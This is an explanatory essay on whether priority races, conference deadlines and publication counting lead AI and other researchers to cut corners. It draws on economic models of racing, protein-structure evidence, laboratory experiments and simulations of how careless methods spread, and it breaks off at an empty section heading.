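# Do priority races and publication incentives make AI work less safe?

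## How AI research is rewarded, and what cutting corners means

In a priority race, two or more teams work on the same scientific problem at the same time, each hoping to scoop the others by publishing first. AI companies compete in a release race, in which each tries to bring out a more capable model before its competitors do. Coming first earns researchers reputation and jobs, and it earns companies money and standing. These rewards might make AI work less safe by drawing people away from AI safety research, which is work on preventing harm from capable AI systems. They might also make people less careful in whatever they work on. It is also possible that the rewards do neither, or that they do enough good to make up for the damage.

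### Credit as pay

The standard account of priority comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who in 1957 asked why scientists quarrel so bitterly over who made a discovery first, as Newton and Leibniz did over the calculus. He thought vanity was a poor explanation, because onlookers with nothing to gain joined in. His own explanation was about property. Once a scientist publishes a result, anyone can use it without paying a fee. Stein's *Week 5*, a set of lecture slides on the economics of science, quotes Merton's conclusion that property rights in science shrink to "just this one", other people's recognition of the scientist's part in the result.

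Under the priority rule, most of that recognition goes to whoever publishes the discovery first, although Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that in structural biology the winner's advantage is smaller than scientists believe. Near ties are common enough for the rule to matter. In 1961 Merton assembled 264 cases of multiple discovery, in which different people reached the same result.

Economists later explained why the priority rule is useful. Discoverers can hardly keep the knowledge from basic research to themselves and sell it, so a market left to itself would fund too little of that research. The rule rewards them with credit instead, but only if they disclose their results, which is why Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) treat it as an incentive scheme for making knowledge public. David argues in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"* that disclosure also lets other scientists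 discard a finding that proves unreliable or build on one that they have confirmed.

Scientists do seem to accept other rewards in place of some pay. Stein summarises a 2004 study by Scott Stern of biology postdocs, researchers in temporary posts after the doctorate, who held several job offers at once. Stern compared each person's offers with one another, so differences in talent between people did not affect the result. The postdocs accepted about 20% less pay in exchange for more scientific freedom, such as permission to publish their discoveries. Scientific freedom is not the same as credit, but scientists who may not publish have little chance of getting credit.

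Svante Pääbo, the geneticist who led the sequencing of the Neanderthal genome, wrote in his memoir that a team that does every analysis needed for the complete story risks letting a faster rival publish first. Even if the slower team's paper is better, he wrote, people see it as mopping up the details.

### What is different about AI

Much AI research goes to a few large annual conferences with fixed deadlines. In most sciences, the main journals take submissions year-round, so a researcher can finish a check before submitting. The best-known general AI conferences are the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions in 2026 and accepted 5,355 (27.4%), according to its retrospective on that year's reviewing (ICLR,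 2026). Some 18,000 reviewers wrote about 76,000 reviews.

Those reviewers work unpaid, and some review only because the conference requires authors to. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) adds that submissions have grown far faster than the number of people qualified to judge them. Verdicts therefore depend partly on luck, and authors know this. When ICML introduced a policy under which authors rank their own papers, it warned that noisy scores can encourage people to submit more borderline work in the hope of getting lucky.

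Conferences are also slow. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) puts the time from submission to presentation at nearly seven months, long enough for a result to become outdated. AI researchers avoid this delay by posting preprints, which are papers put online, usually on arXiv, before or without peer review. A preprint can appear within days, and it carries a date. NeurIPS (2026) accepts this use in its handbook for authors and reviewers. It wants authors to have "the date-stamp of a public preprint", and it gives preprints the same weight as published papers when reviewers judge whether a submission is new.

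The handbook also gives some protection to researchers who are scooped. Reviewers should not, as a rule, reject a submission because of similar work that went online after 1 March 2026, about nine weeks before the deadline. Preprints posted before then still count as earlier work. The rule covers only acceptance, so later researchers can still cite whichever paper they saw first.

Papers and citations then influence hiring. The full impact of research often shows only after years, and universities and funders have to award jobs, tenure, grants and computing time well before that. In explaining its 2027 submission policies, ICLR describes publication as an intermediate signal of quality for such decisions. *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* (2026) describes a loop that can follow in the neighbouring field of software engineering, where employers use publication counts to select applicants,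 and researchers submit and resubmit more papers and end up too busy writing to combine their results into larger theories. ICLR's organisers see similar pressure in AI, where competition for jobs pushes established researchers as well as newcomers to use AI tools to write more papers than anyone can review.

Companies employ many of the field's leading researchers but do not depend on scientific credit. Azoulay (2024), in slides for a course on innovation, contrasts science, which rewards priority and openness, with technology, which rewards secrecy. An AI company does both. It publishes some of its work, which helps it recruit, and withholds what would help a competitor. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report gave test results but left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety.

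Researchers had already accepted some of these omissions several years earlier. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues report a 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Of these, 84% thought that researchers must always share an outline of their methods, but only 22% thought that they must always share the trained model. Academics and company researchers did not differ significantly.

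### A student's year

A hypothetical doctoral student, working to the real calendar of 2026, has a method that seems to make language models refuse dangerous requests more reliably. It has worked in three training runs, but she would like to do ten because results vary with the random numbers that start each run. She also suspects that she has tuned her method more thoroughly than the older one she compares it with, which would make hers look better than it is.

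ICML's call for papers set a deadline of 28 January, with no extensions. On 27 January, a researcher has finished three runs of her experiment, but the extra runs are not done. She could wait until May, but she submits with three and says so in the paper. In February she hears that another group has a similar idea. ICML allows preprints during review, so she posts hers at once to establish its date, rather than finish the extra runs first and risk coming second.

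Suppose a researcher's ICML reviews arrive on 24 March and ask for a fairer comparison with an older method. She could spend April on it, but the paper may be accepted as it is, so she works on her next paper instead. ICML's decisions come out on 30 April, according to AI Scholar's conference listing *ICML 2026*, and her paper is rejected. The NeurIPS deadline for full papers is 6 May, according to its *Call For Papers 2026*, which leaves her six days to do a comparison that needs three weeks.

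Authors have even less time in the autumn. NeurIPS forbids them to submit a paper elsewhere while it is under review, and it scheduled its decisions for 24 September. ICLR closed its call for papers on 25 September, so an author rejected by NeurIPS had at most a day to revise. After that, the next of the three deadlines is ICML's, on 22 January 2027.

Nobody in this story is dishonest, and the conferences do encourage careful checking. ICLR's call tells authors who are not completely certain of their results to "keep working rather than submitting now", and promises that the conference will still be there next year. It also publishes every submission with the authors' names, including rejected ones, which gives her a personal reason to check. But a student whose funding is running out may not be able to wait a year. The checks would also do little to help her paper in review. NeurIPS requires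 authors to fill in a checklist on matters such as reproducibility, but its handbook tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection. The main text is limited to nine pages, so seven more runs would probably go into an appendix, which reviewers do not have to read.

### A model release

Another imaginary team, at an AI company, has finished training a model, and managers have set a release date six weeks away. The team has to test whether the model will help people break into computer networks, whether it stays within the limits its developers set, and whether outside testers can persuade it to do what it normally refuses.

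Much is decided before testing starts, because somebody allowed six weeks for it without knowing what the tests would find. In the third week, one test gives a worrying but unclear result. The team can spend two weeks investigating it, or write it down and move on. In the fourth week, a competitor announces a better model. In the fifth, engineers retrain part of the system to fix a fault, so the earlier tests were run on a slightly different model from the one customers will get. Repeating them would make the team miss its deadline.

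The student chose her own deadline and ran her own checks. In the company, the testers may have no say over the deadline, and the managers who do are responsible for revenue as well as safety. The student's mistakes would waste other researchers' time and damage her reputation, while the company's can harm people who have never heard of the model. But a company can release a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI, worried about malicious use, first released a small version of its language model GPT-2 and, as Zhang and colleagues recount, waited eight months to release the full one.

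### Problem choice and care

Arguments about these pressures often conflate problem choice, which is what questions researchers decide to work on, with care, which is how thoroughly they check their work. The two are separate, because a researcher who chooses an urgent safety question can still study it badly. ICLR's organisers draw a similar distinction when they say that reviewers judge a paper on two independent scales: correctness, meaning whether convincing evidence backs the main claims, and significance, meaning whether the finding is new, unexpected and important.

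Rewards can change which problems researchers work on without changing how carefully they work, or the reverse. If high salaries draw a hundred people from safety research into building more capable models, the field's mix of problems has changed, though each of them may be as careful as before. In the 2019 survey, 68% of respondents said that AI safety, defined broadly enough to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, deserved more priority than it had. Their answers are opinions about what the field should do and don't show what they went on to study, or why.

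Some familiar complaints are about which projects researchers choose, not how carefully they work. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, object to "thinly sliced contributions", large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme. Such papers waste reviewers' time and reflect which projects people find worth doing, but they are poor evidence of carelessness because each one may be correct.

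Corner-cutting means leaving out checks or tests that people would have done without pressure from rivals or rewards. A researcher who skips a test because nobody has invented it yet, or because no budget would ever cover it, has not cut a corner. Corner-cutting is therefore hard to prove, because the proof needs some idea of what the same people would have done without that pressure. For example, the organisers of ICLR 2026 found many submissions that cited papers which do not exist, a known fault of text from language models, and rejected every paper in which they confirmed such a reference. Those researchers plainly had not checked their bibliographies, but the number of rejections does not show whether they would have done so without a deadline.

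Corner-cutting also takes two forms, unchecked research claims and shortened product testing, which need different evidence. An unchecked research claim is a statement in a paper that the researchers did not test as they should have. The paper is public, so anyone with the skill and computing power can attempt a replication, repeating the study to see whether its result holds. Product testing happens inside a company, so outsiders mostly learn that it was shortened from what the company publishes, from staff who talk, or from failures after release. An unchecked claim can also leave a product with a weak safeguard, if a company relies on the student's method and the method does not really work.

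### Four views and where they part

Some argue that racing for priority makes researchers rush, so the most popular problems get the hastiest work. Others argue that counting publications favours weak methods even when nobody feels hurried, because groups that check their work less publish more, win the jobs and train the next generation. Defenders of competition for credit hold that it does more good than harm, since it gets results published early and gives rivals a reason to find each other's mistakes. Still others think academic credit matters much less than competition between AI companies, which decide when a system is ready for the public.

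These views disagree about facts as well as values. If racing causes haste, the same kind of researcher should check less when a rival is close. If counting papers is to blame, careless groups should do better in hiring, and their errors should not be exposed in time to prevent it. The defence of competition depends on how often anyone tests a claim after it is published, and on how much sooner competition produces good results. The case against the companies needs evidence that they shorten tests when a competitor's release is near, and would otherwise have tested for longer. People who could work on safety but do not may be following the rewards, or they may find other questions more interesting.

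## The view that racing to publish first makes researchers rush

Charles Darwin disliked the custom of naming a species after whoever first described it, because he thought it rewarded "hasty and careless work". In 2017, editors of the biology journal *eLife* wrote that many of them knew researchers who had rushed a study into print without all the necessary controls because they feared being scooped. Hill and Stein (2025) quote both complaints in *Race to the Bottom*, which tries to measure the damage.

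Economists had by then given the complaint a theory, in *Toward a new economics of science* (Dasgupta and David, 1994), which set out to explain the economic logic of scientific institutions, including the priority rule. One problem, according to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, is that scientists care a great deal about who makes a discovery, while society does not. Effort that goes purely into coming first may therefore add nothing to knowledge. Dasgupta and David also thought that scientists' norms kept much of this waste in check, helped by the same people having to deal with one another repeatedly. They concluded that the rules of open science cannot allocate research effort optimally but serve the long-run growth of knowledge well, given what society is willing to spend on it.

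They did warn that competition for priority can lead researchers into what they called "deviant" behaviour. One of their examples came from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, where researchers deliberately delayed sharing their experimental data. Hill and Stein used the same field to study a different behaviour, publishing before the work is ready. They argue that a scientist who fears a rival will stop work too early, and that the most important problems get the poorest work because they attract the most rivals. The second claim is less obvious than the first, and they built a model to show how it follows.

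### When to stop working and publish

In the model, two scientists have the same idea and work on it separately. Each first decides how much to invest in getting the project started. In structural biology, most of that investment goes into growing a crystal of the protein, which often fails. An investment of I succeeds with probability g(I), which rises with I at a diminishing rate. A scientist who gets started then chooses her maturation time, m, which is how long she works on the project before publishing.

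Quality, Q(m), rises with m, steeply at first and then more slowly towards a ceiling of 1. The project also has a potential, P, which both scientists can judge before they start. The finished project is worth P × Q(m), so a scientist who stops at a quality of 0.8 has achieved 80% of its potential value. Whoever finishes first receives a share F of the finished project's value as credit, and the other receives a smaller share, S. Hill and Stein set S above zero, unlike many earlier models of races, because the second team in a real race usually gets some credit.

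Neither scientist can see what the other is doing. Each knows how likely her rival was to start, but not whether or when the rival did. If the rival did start, she considers every starting time from Δ before her own to Δ after it equally likely. She can therefore never discover that she has a safe lead, or that she is too far behind to bother.

Once she has started, her expected payoff is

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πF + (1 − π)S]

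Here r is the rate at which credit loses value while she waits for it (the discount rate), and π is the probability that she finishes first. Working longer raises Q(m) but delays the reward and lowers π.

A scientist who knows that she has no rival only has to weigh quality against delay. Hill and Stein show in their appendix that she should stop when

Q′(m) / Q(m) = r

The left side is the project's rate of improvement as a proportion of its current quality. She publishes when that rate falls to the rate at which her credit loses value.

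A possible rival makes waiting more expensive. Each extra unit of time lowers π by g/(2Δ), because a rival exists with probability g and may finish at any moment in a window 2Δ long. Each unit of π that she loses costs her F − S in credit. If both scientists work equally long, each wins half of the races that take place and so expects a share of F − g(F − S)/2. Dividing the loss by that share gives the condition for an equilibrium, in which neither scientist could do better by changing only her own m:

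Q′(m) / Q(m) = r + g(F − S) / (Δ × [2F − g(F − S)])

Projects improve more slowly as they mature, so both scientists stop sooner when the right side is larger. The right side increases when a rival is more likely (higher g), when the winner gets a larger share of the credit (higher F relative to S), and when the two are likely to have started close together (smaller Δ).

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Time is measured in years, and quality follows the curve Q = 1 − e^(−m). The discount rate is 0.1, Δ is 0.5, the winner's credit is 1 and the runner-up's is 0.5. For this curve, the left side of the condition equals 1/(e^m − 1). If R is the right side, the best maturation time is ln(1 + 1/R), which gives a quality of 1/(1 + R).

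| Chance that a rival has started (g) | Right side of the condition (R) | Maturation time in years (m) | Quality (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0.10 | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 1.77 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

When g is 0.8, a scientist who keeps working loses expected credit at a rate of 50% a year to the risk of coming second, and another 10% a year to delay. She publishes after less than a year, and the quality of her work is almost a third lower than it would have been without rivals.

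Both scientists lose by rushing. Each can expect a payoff worth 0.45 of the project's potential when both publish after 0.98 years, but 0.57 if both take the full 2.40 years. However, a scientist who takes 2.40 years while her rival hurries can expect only 0.43, and if her rival takes 2.40 years, she can gain by finishing a little earlier. Taking 2.40 years would also be best for society, since it does not matter to anyone else which of the two finishes first.

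The size of the loss depends heavily on how unequal the credit is. If the runner-up received 0.9 instead of 0.5, with g still at 0.8, both scientists would work for 1.86 years and reach a quality of 0.85.

### Why important projects suffer most

Hill and Stein prove three propositions. The first is that as a rival becomes more likely, maturation time shortens and quality falls, as the table shows. The second is that projects with higher potential attract more investment and are therefore more likely to end in a race. Together these imply the third, that projects with higher potential have shorter maturation times and lower quality.

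The second proposition holds because crowding makes a project less attractive but cannot fully cancel out the appeal of its importance. If an important project drew no more investment than a minor one, it would be no more crowded, so the same investment would bring a larger expected reward. Scientists would therefore want to invest more in it than in the minor one.

In the model, a problem's potential, P, has no direct effect on how long a scientist works on it, because P multiplies the whole payoff and so drops out of the condition for stopping. Without rivals, a scientist would work on an important problem exactly as long as on a trivial one. Importance therefore does harm only by attracting rivals. This can be tested, because the harm should be smaller among scientists who do not care about coming first.

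### The evidence from protein structures

Structural biologists once had a custom that prevented many of these races. When one group announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other groups usually let it work out the structure without competition. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, and structural biologists now keep quiet about what they are working on.

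Structural biologists work out most protein structures by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein. The X-rays scatter into a pattern of spots, and the biologists build a model of the protein's atoms and adjust it until it fits the pattern. They can spend more time growing a better crystal, which gives sharper data, or adjusting the model, and they decide when the fit is good enough.

Since the late 1990s, nearly all journals and funders have required scientists to deposit their protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The bank's software scores every structure, including old ones, so scientists don't score their own work. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores into an index of quality. Resolution measures how much detail the X-ray data contain. R-free measures how well the model fits a tenth of the data that the scientist set aside while building it. The third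 score counts places where the model bends the protein's chain at angles that are probably mistakes. None of the three depends on whether anyone finds the protein interesting. Citations, which other fields often use as a substitute for quality, also reflect importance and fame.

Hill and Stein measured each structure's potential by predicting how often other papers would cite it in its first three years, using only what scientists could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. The prediction is rough and accounts for about 18% of the variation in citation rank. They counted a race when two teams had worked on the same or a very similar protein and the loser had deposited its structure before the winner's became public. They measured maturation time from the X-ray session to the deposit. This leaves out the months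 a scientist may spend growing crystals, so they treat their results on time more cautiously than those on quality.

Hill and Stein's main results come from 16,215 structures by university and company scientists, each the first of its kind in the archive. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, an increase of more than 60% on a base of about 6%. Scientists finished the structures of the high-potential proteins more than two months faster, and those structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

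Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same senior scientist to check whether the quality gap arose because careless scientists prefer glamorous proteins. The gap shrank to about 0.5 standard deviations but remained clear, so most of it exists between projects led by the same scientist. The difference in time also shrank, and was no longer statistically significant. Lower standards at prominent journals do not explain the quality gap either, since it also appears among structures published in the same journal.

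A more direct test gives a weaker result. Hill and Stein found that structures that had been in a race took about five months less than those that had not, but were of almost the same quality. They attribute the weaker result to measurement. Scientists hurry when they think they may have a rival, but many who hurry have none, and others are in a race without suspecting it.

To get around this problem, they used the fact that human proteins, which matter more for medicine, are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race than proteins from other organisms. They estimate that a difference in competition of this size shortens the work by about two months and lowers its quality by 0.2 standard deviations. The estimate is right only if competition alone explains why work on human proteins differs in quality. Human proteins are no more complex than others by the available measures, which supports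 this assumption, but nobody can check every other difference.

### Are important proteins just harder?

Important proteins may be harder to solve. If so, they would have worse scores even if nobody hurried.

Hill and Stein first reply that difficulty is hard to predict from the kind of information they used to measure potential. A change in one amino acid, the unit from which proteins are built, can decide whether a protein crystallises at all. Larger proteins, however, are harder to crystallise and to model, so Hill and Stein adjusted for weight, number of atoms and number of amino acids. The adjustment raised the share of variation in quality that they could explain from about 7% to 21%, but it reduced the effect of potential by only about 10%, because important proteins are not much larger than others. The adjustment accounts only for the kinds of difficulty that come with size.

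Their second reply compares structural-genomics groups with other scientists, which doesn't require a measure of difficulty. Since the early 2000s, these publicly funded groups have been solving protein structures to map as many different shapes as possible. They care much less about priority than other scientists do, and have published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for everyone else. If important proteins get worse structures only because they are harder to solve, these groups should also produce worse structures for them, by the same margin.

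Structural-genomics groups also produce worse structures for important proteins, but the drop in quality is smaller. From low-potential to high-potential proteins, quality falls by about 0.65 standard deviations among university and company scientists in this comparison, and by about 0.26 among structural-genomics groups. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4, to competition. For low-potential proteins, where there is little to race for, the two kinds of scientists produce structures of similar quality. University and company scientists spend less time on important proteins than on minor ones, whereas structural-genomics groups spend slightly more.

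The fall of 0.26 among scientists who supposedly do not race may mean that the structural-genomics groups race a little too, since they publish some of their structures. In that case, the true effect of competition is larger than 0.4. Or it may mean that important proteins are somewhat harder, which would also explain why these groups spend longer on them. Hill and Stein think both may be true and regard 0.4 as a conservative estimate. But if important proteins are harder, the objection is partly right, because difficulty could account for as much as 40% of the original gap.

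The comparison has its own weakness because it assumes that difficulty rises with importance equally steeply in both groups, yet structural-genomics groups tend to take on smaller, less studied proteins. They also deposit their structures more than a year sooner on average, without any general loss of quality. Hill and Stein reasonably attribute this speed to the groups seldom stopping to write a paper. But that means their measure of maturation time includes a good deal of writing, so a shorter time need not mean less care with the structure itself.

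### Asking scientists directly

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment, which let them vary competition themselves. They wrote to just over 3,000 structural biologists and received 309 complete answers. They asked each person to imagine having preliminary results for a project. Some read that the work would probably go to a leading journal such as *Science*, and others that it would go to a medium-impact journal in their field. On average, the first group put the chance that they had a rival team at 72%, and the second group put it at 57%.

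A second question varied whether scientists were likely to have a competitor. Those told they almost certainly had none said they would submit a paper after 17 months, compared with 11 months for those told they almost certainly had one. Respondents also said which of six checks they would do first, such as replicating the key experiments or reviewing their code. Scores for these checks were 3.4% lower among scientists with a likely competitor. Scores for the checks that matter most, replicating key experiments and running additional ones, were between 5% and 10% lower.

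The drop in time is about ten times the drop in checks. Scientists may be reluctant to admit that they would skip a check, even in an anonymous survey. Or they may plan to do nearly all the same checks by working longer hours or putting other projects aside. In that case, a race would make them work faster but not much more careless. The survey does not show which explanation is right. The scientists were also answering about imaginary projects, and about nine in ten of those invited did not complete the survey.

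The same questions went to almost 100,000 researchers across the sciences, of whom 8,237 answered in full. In every field, from ecology to optics and social psychology, people said they would finish sooner if they had a rival. Ten of the 11 estimates suggested they would also do fewer checks, and nine of those were statistically significant. Structural biology was not unusual in these respects, but a project's importance was an especially strong sign of competition there. Hill and Stein suggest this is because structural biologists have something like a map of unsolved proteins and can agree on which ones matter, while researchers in a less orderly field may not know where their rivals are heading. A race in such a field could still cause haste, but less of it would be concentrated on the most important problems. The survey did not include computer science.

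### Racing in the laboratory

In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) measured what people do when real money depends on speed. They planned to recruit at most 260 students at Arizona State University. A journal reviewed their design before they collected the data, so they could not pick a convenient hypothesis afterwards.

Each student saw a grid of 25 black tiles, each hiding yellow or blue, and had to guess which colour was more common. Students could click to reveal at most one tile a second. A correct guess earned 15 cents and a wrong one cost 15 cents. The tiles stood for evidence, and students could guess at any point. The researchers calculated that after seeing six yellow tiles and one blue, for example, a student who guessed yellow would be correct about 88% of the time.

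One group of students played alone for 20 minutes. The other group played the same grids against the recorded times and guesses of an earlier player. If that player had guessed correctly before the student did, the student neither won nor lost anything on that grid, whether their own guess was right or wrong. As expected, students with a competitor opened fewer tiles before guessing and were less accurate. Their game lasted until they had finished the grids, so the competitor was their only reason to hurry.

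Defenders of competition might reply that people can respond to a rival by working harder instead of checking less. Tiokhin and Derex tested this with a version of their experiment in which students had to solve an arithmetic problem before opening each tile, so those who worked faster could gather the same evidence in less time. They found no evidence that competition made students solve the problems faster, but the result was inconclusive, so competition may still affect effort.

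The effect on searching was larger in a second laboratory game. In *Decisions from experience*, a study of 277 people who could draw samples before choosing between options, those working alone took 14 samples on average, while those under competition took four and made worse choices overall. According to the study, searching so little may still be sensible for a player with a rival, since further samples may not be worth the risk of losing the option. Hill and Stein's scientists likewise do worse research because they respond sensibly to the rewards they face, even if none of them is lazy or dishonest.

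Neither game shows how large the effect would be in a real laboratory, where researchers have reputations to protect and colleagues who may object. In one respect, the tile game may reward care more than science does. A competitor who guessed too early and was wrong left the prize open, so taking more time was a better strategy against a very hasty opponent. In science, a researcher can get credit for publishing a mistaken result first and keep it for years before anyone finds the error.

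### Who repairs the damage, and at what cost

Lower quality at first publication may not matter much if someone soon improves on it. Hill and Stein checked whether anyone later deposited a better version of each protein's structure. Using the structural-genomics groups to estimate what scientists would do without a race, they found that later deposits eventually closed about three-quarters of the gap in quality.

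Their remaining complaint is that rushing wastes work. Suppose a scientist could solve a protein's structure to a resolution of 2.5 ångströms in a year (lower numbers are better, and an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Fearing a rival, she stops after six months with a resolution of 3.0. Anyone who wants the better version usually has to grow a new crystal and start again, which takes a full year. The better structure then takes a year and a half of work in total, when the first scientist could have produced it in one year.

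Hurried work doesn't always cause this waste. In 1960 the ornithologist Charles Sibley published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 species of bird. Hill and Stein point out that if he had rushed out a survey of 350 species a year earlier, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work. Racing therefore does the most harm when a hurried first step spoils everything that follows, as when a scientist contaminates samples or fails to assign patients to treatments at random.

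Hill and Stein estimated the total cost by multiplying the number of repeat deposits since the archive opened in 1971 by the price of solving a structure, which they put at about $120,000. Their estimates ranged from $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion, using prices between $80,000 and $160,000 and stricter and looser definitions of a repeat. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

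The lower part of that range is easier to defend. The top figure counts all 54,816 repeat deposits, but only about 20,000 of them improved on the earlier structure, after allowing for deposits that were themselves part of a race. Counting only those improvements gives a range of roughly $1.5 billion to $3.3 billion. That still assumes a more careful first attempt would have made the repeat unnecessary, but scientists also solve a protein again for other reasons, such as to see how a drug binds to it. Some scientists may also have saved money by starting from the earlier model. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out projects that scientists never began because they were redoing someone else's.

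It also leaves out the harm done while people wait for a better structure. When someone did improve a structure, the better version took 3.1 years to appear on average, while the race had brought the first version forward by a few months. The early version may be good enough for a biologist who only wants to know roughly what a protein does. But someone designing a drug to fit it generally needs a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better, and about 35% of the first structures from university and company scientists fall short of that.

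## The view that counting publications favours weak methods

In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist who knows she has no rival takes her time. Other critics think counting papers would spread careless work even if nobody raced. Even when a careful research group has no rivals on its problem, its students will struggle to get jobs if it publishes less than a sloppier group working on something else.

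Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, compare this process to biological evolution. Selection can act on any trait that varies, affects how many offspring an animal leaves, and passes to those offspring. Research habits meet equivalent conditions, because groups work in different ways, some ways lead to more publications and better jobs, and students learn them from their supervisors. Giraffes evolved long necks because those with longer necks got more food and left more young, not because individuals stretched. In the same way, a field can become less careful without any scientist deciding to be less careful.

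Smaldino and McElreath also point to signs that the competition has grown. Junior evolutionary biologists had an average of 12.5 papers when the French research agency CNRS hired them in 2005, and 22 in 2013.

### How careful laboratories lose out

To check that the argument works, Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 laboratories that test hypotheses and publish the results. Each laboratory has a power, W, which is its chance of detecting a true hypothesis. It also has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which stands for how rigorous its methods are. Effort slows a laboratory down. In each period, it starts a study with probability

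1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

In return, effort lowers the false-positive rate, which is the chance that the laboratory "confirms" a hypothesis that is false:

W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

Every laboratory begins with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. One in ten new hypotheses is true. Laboratories can always publish positive results about new hypotheses, but never negative ones.

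After each period, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten and copies the one that has built up the most credit from publishing. The copy inherits its parent's methods, sometimes with a small random change. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation for a million periods and repeated it 50 times.

In the simulation that held power at 0.8 and let effort change, effort fell to almost nothing. According to the model's formula, a laboratory with the minimum effort has a false-positive rate of 67%, and about 88% of the new findings it publishes are false. Random changes raised effort as often as they lowered it, but laboratories with less effort published more, so their methods were copied more often.

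### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. As before, one hypothesis in ten is true and power is 0.8. A careful laboratory has a false-positive rate of 5%. A hurried one has a rate of 10% but runs twice as many studies in the same time.

| | Careful laboratory | Hurried laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses tested | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| True hypotheses among them | 100 | 200 |
| Correct positive results | 80 | 160 |
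| False positive results | 45 | 180 |
| All positive results | 125 | 340 |
| Share of positive results that are true | 64% | 47% |

The hurried laboratory gets about 2.7 times as many positive results, so a committee that counts papers would prefer it. Its haste has some benefit, since it also makes twice as many real discoveries. But it publishes four times as many false findings, and readers cannot tell them from the real ones.

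Speed matters much less in Smaldino and McElreath's own settings. A laboratory that cuts its effort from 75 to 15 runs only 22% more studies, but its false-positive rate rises from 5% to 20%. It gets about two and a half times as many positive results, mainly because it produces more false positives. If scientists could publish negative results as easily as positive ones, its lead would shrink to 22%. The argument therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to publish negative results.

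Negative results seem to be very hard to publish in at least one area of AI. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations describing fluids. In 93% of the articles, researchers claimed to beat the standard methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a comparison with a weak version of the standard method. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers in the field almost never publish when machine learning does worse.

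### Why catching mistakes may not be enough

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, punishing careless laboratories through replication did not stop effort from collapsing, even though a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit that a new paper earned. When half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached the minimum eventually.

To see why in the worked example, suppose other scientists test 1.6% of published results, always reach the right answer, and impose the same penalty of 100 papers for each failure. The average hurried laboratory then loses its whole advantage, because it and the average careful laboratory both end up with credit worth just over 50 papers. But the number of failures varies by luck. About 45% of hurried laboratories would have no more than two, leaving them with credit worth at least 140 papers, while a careful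 laboratory with no failures has only 125. If the most successful laboratories train the next generation of scientists, those scientists will mostly learn hurried methods.

*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers later rebuilt the simulation from its written description, without involving the original authors until the results were in. The main finding held, but rebuilding the simulation exposed a programming error. With the error fixed, the simulated laboratories at first turned almost entirely to replication, because low-effort replications were easy to publish. They returned to new hypotheses once their effort had fallen so low that positive results were common.

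*The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) poses a more serious challenge. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories choose hypotheses at random. Stewart and Plotkin let effort improve the choice of hypotheses as well as the testing, so the chance of testing a true hypothesis rises from 1% for a careless laboratory towards 25% for a very careful one. A laboratory that slightly reduces its effort then picks worse hypotheses but still tests them well enough to reject most of them, so it publishes less. High effort can therefore sustain itself without replication.

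Low effort can also sustain itself in Stewart and Plotkin's model, and a field's outcome depends on its starting point. Laboratories in the model that got better hypotheses without effort became as careless as before. Smaldino and McElreath wrote that existing incentives "necessarily" degrade scientific practice unless something changes. Stewart and Plotkin's result suggests that this claim is too strong, at least in fields where thinking harder about what to test leads to more positive results.

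### Paying for what is easy to measure

Nobody in these simulations responds to rewards, but real people do, and economists have a separate theory of how. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers employees who divide limited attention among several duties. If an employer pays more for one duty, employees move attention to it from the others. This does no harm when the employer can measure and reward everything that matters, but when some duties are hard to measure, paying for the rest draws effort away from them.

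Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Factory workers on piece rates may likewise produce more goods but of lower quality, or wear out the machines. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage even when it can measure one duty well. They thought this might explain why a publication may pay a freelance writer by the word but a staff reporter a salary.

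People outside a research group can easily count its papers but can rarely see how thoroughly it checked them. A scientist who wants a job may therefore spend a spare week on another paper instead of on more checks. This would have the same result as the selection Smaldino and McElreath describe, but much faster, because careless groups wouldn't have to replace careful ones first.

### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

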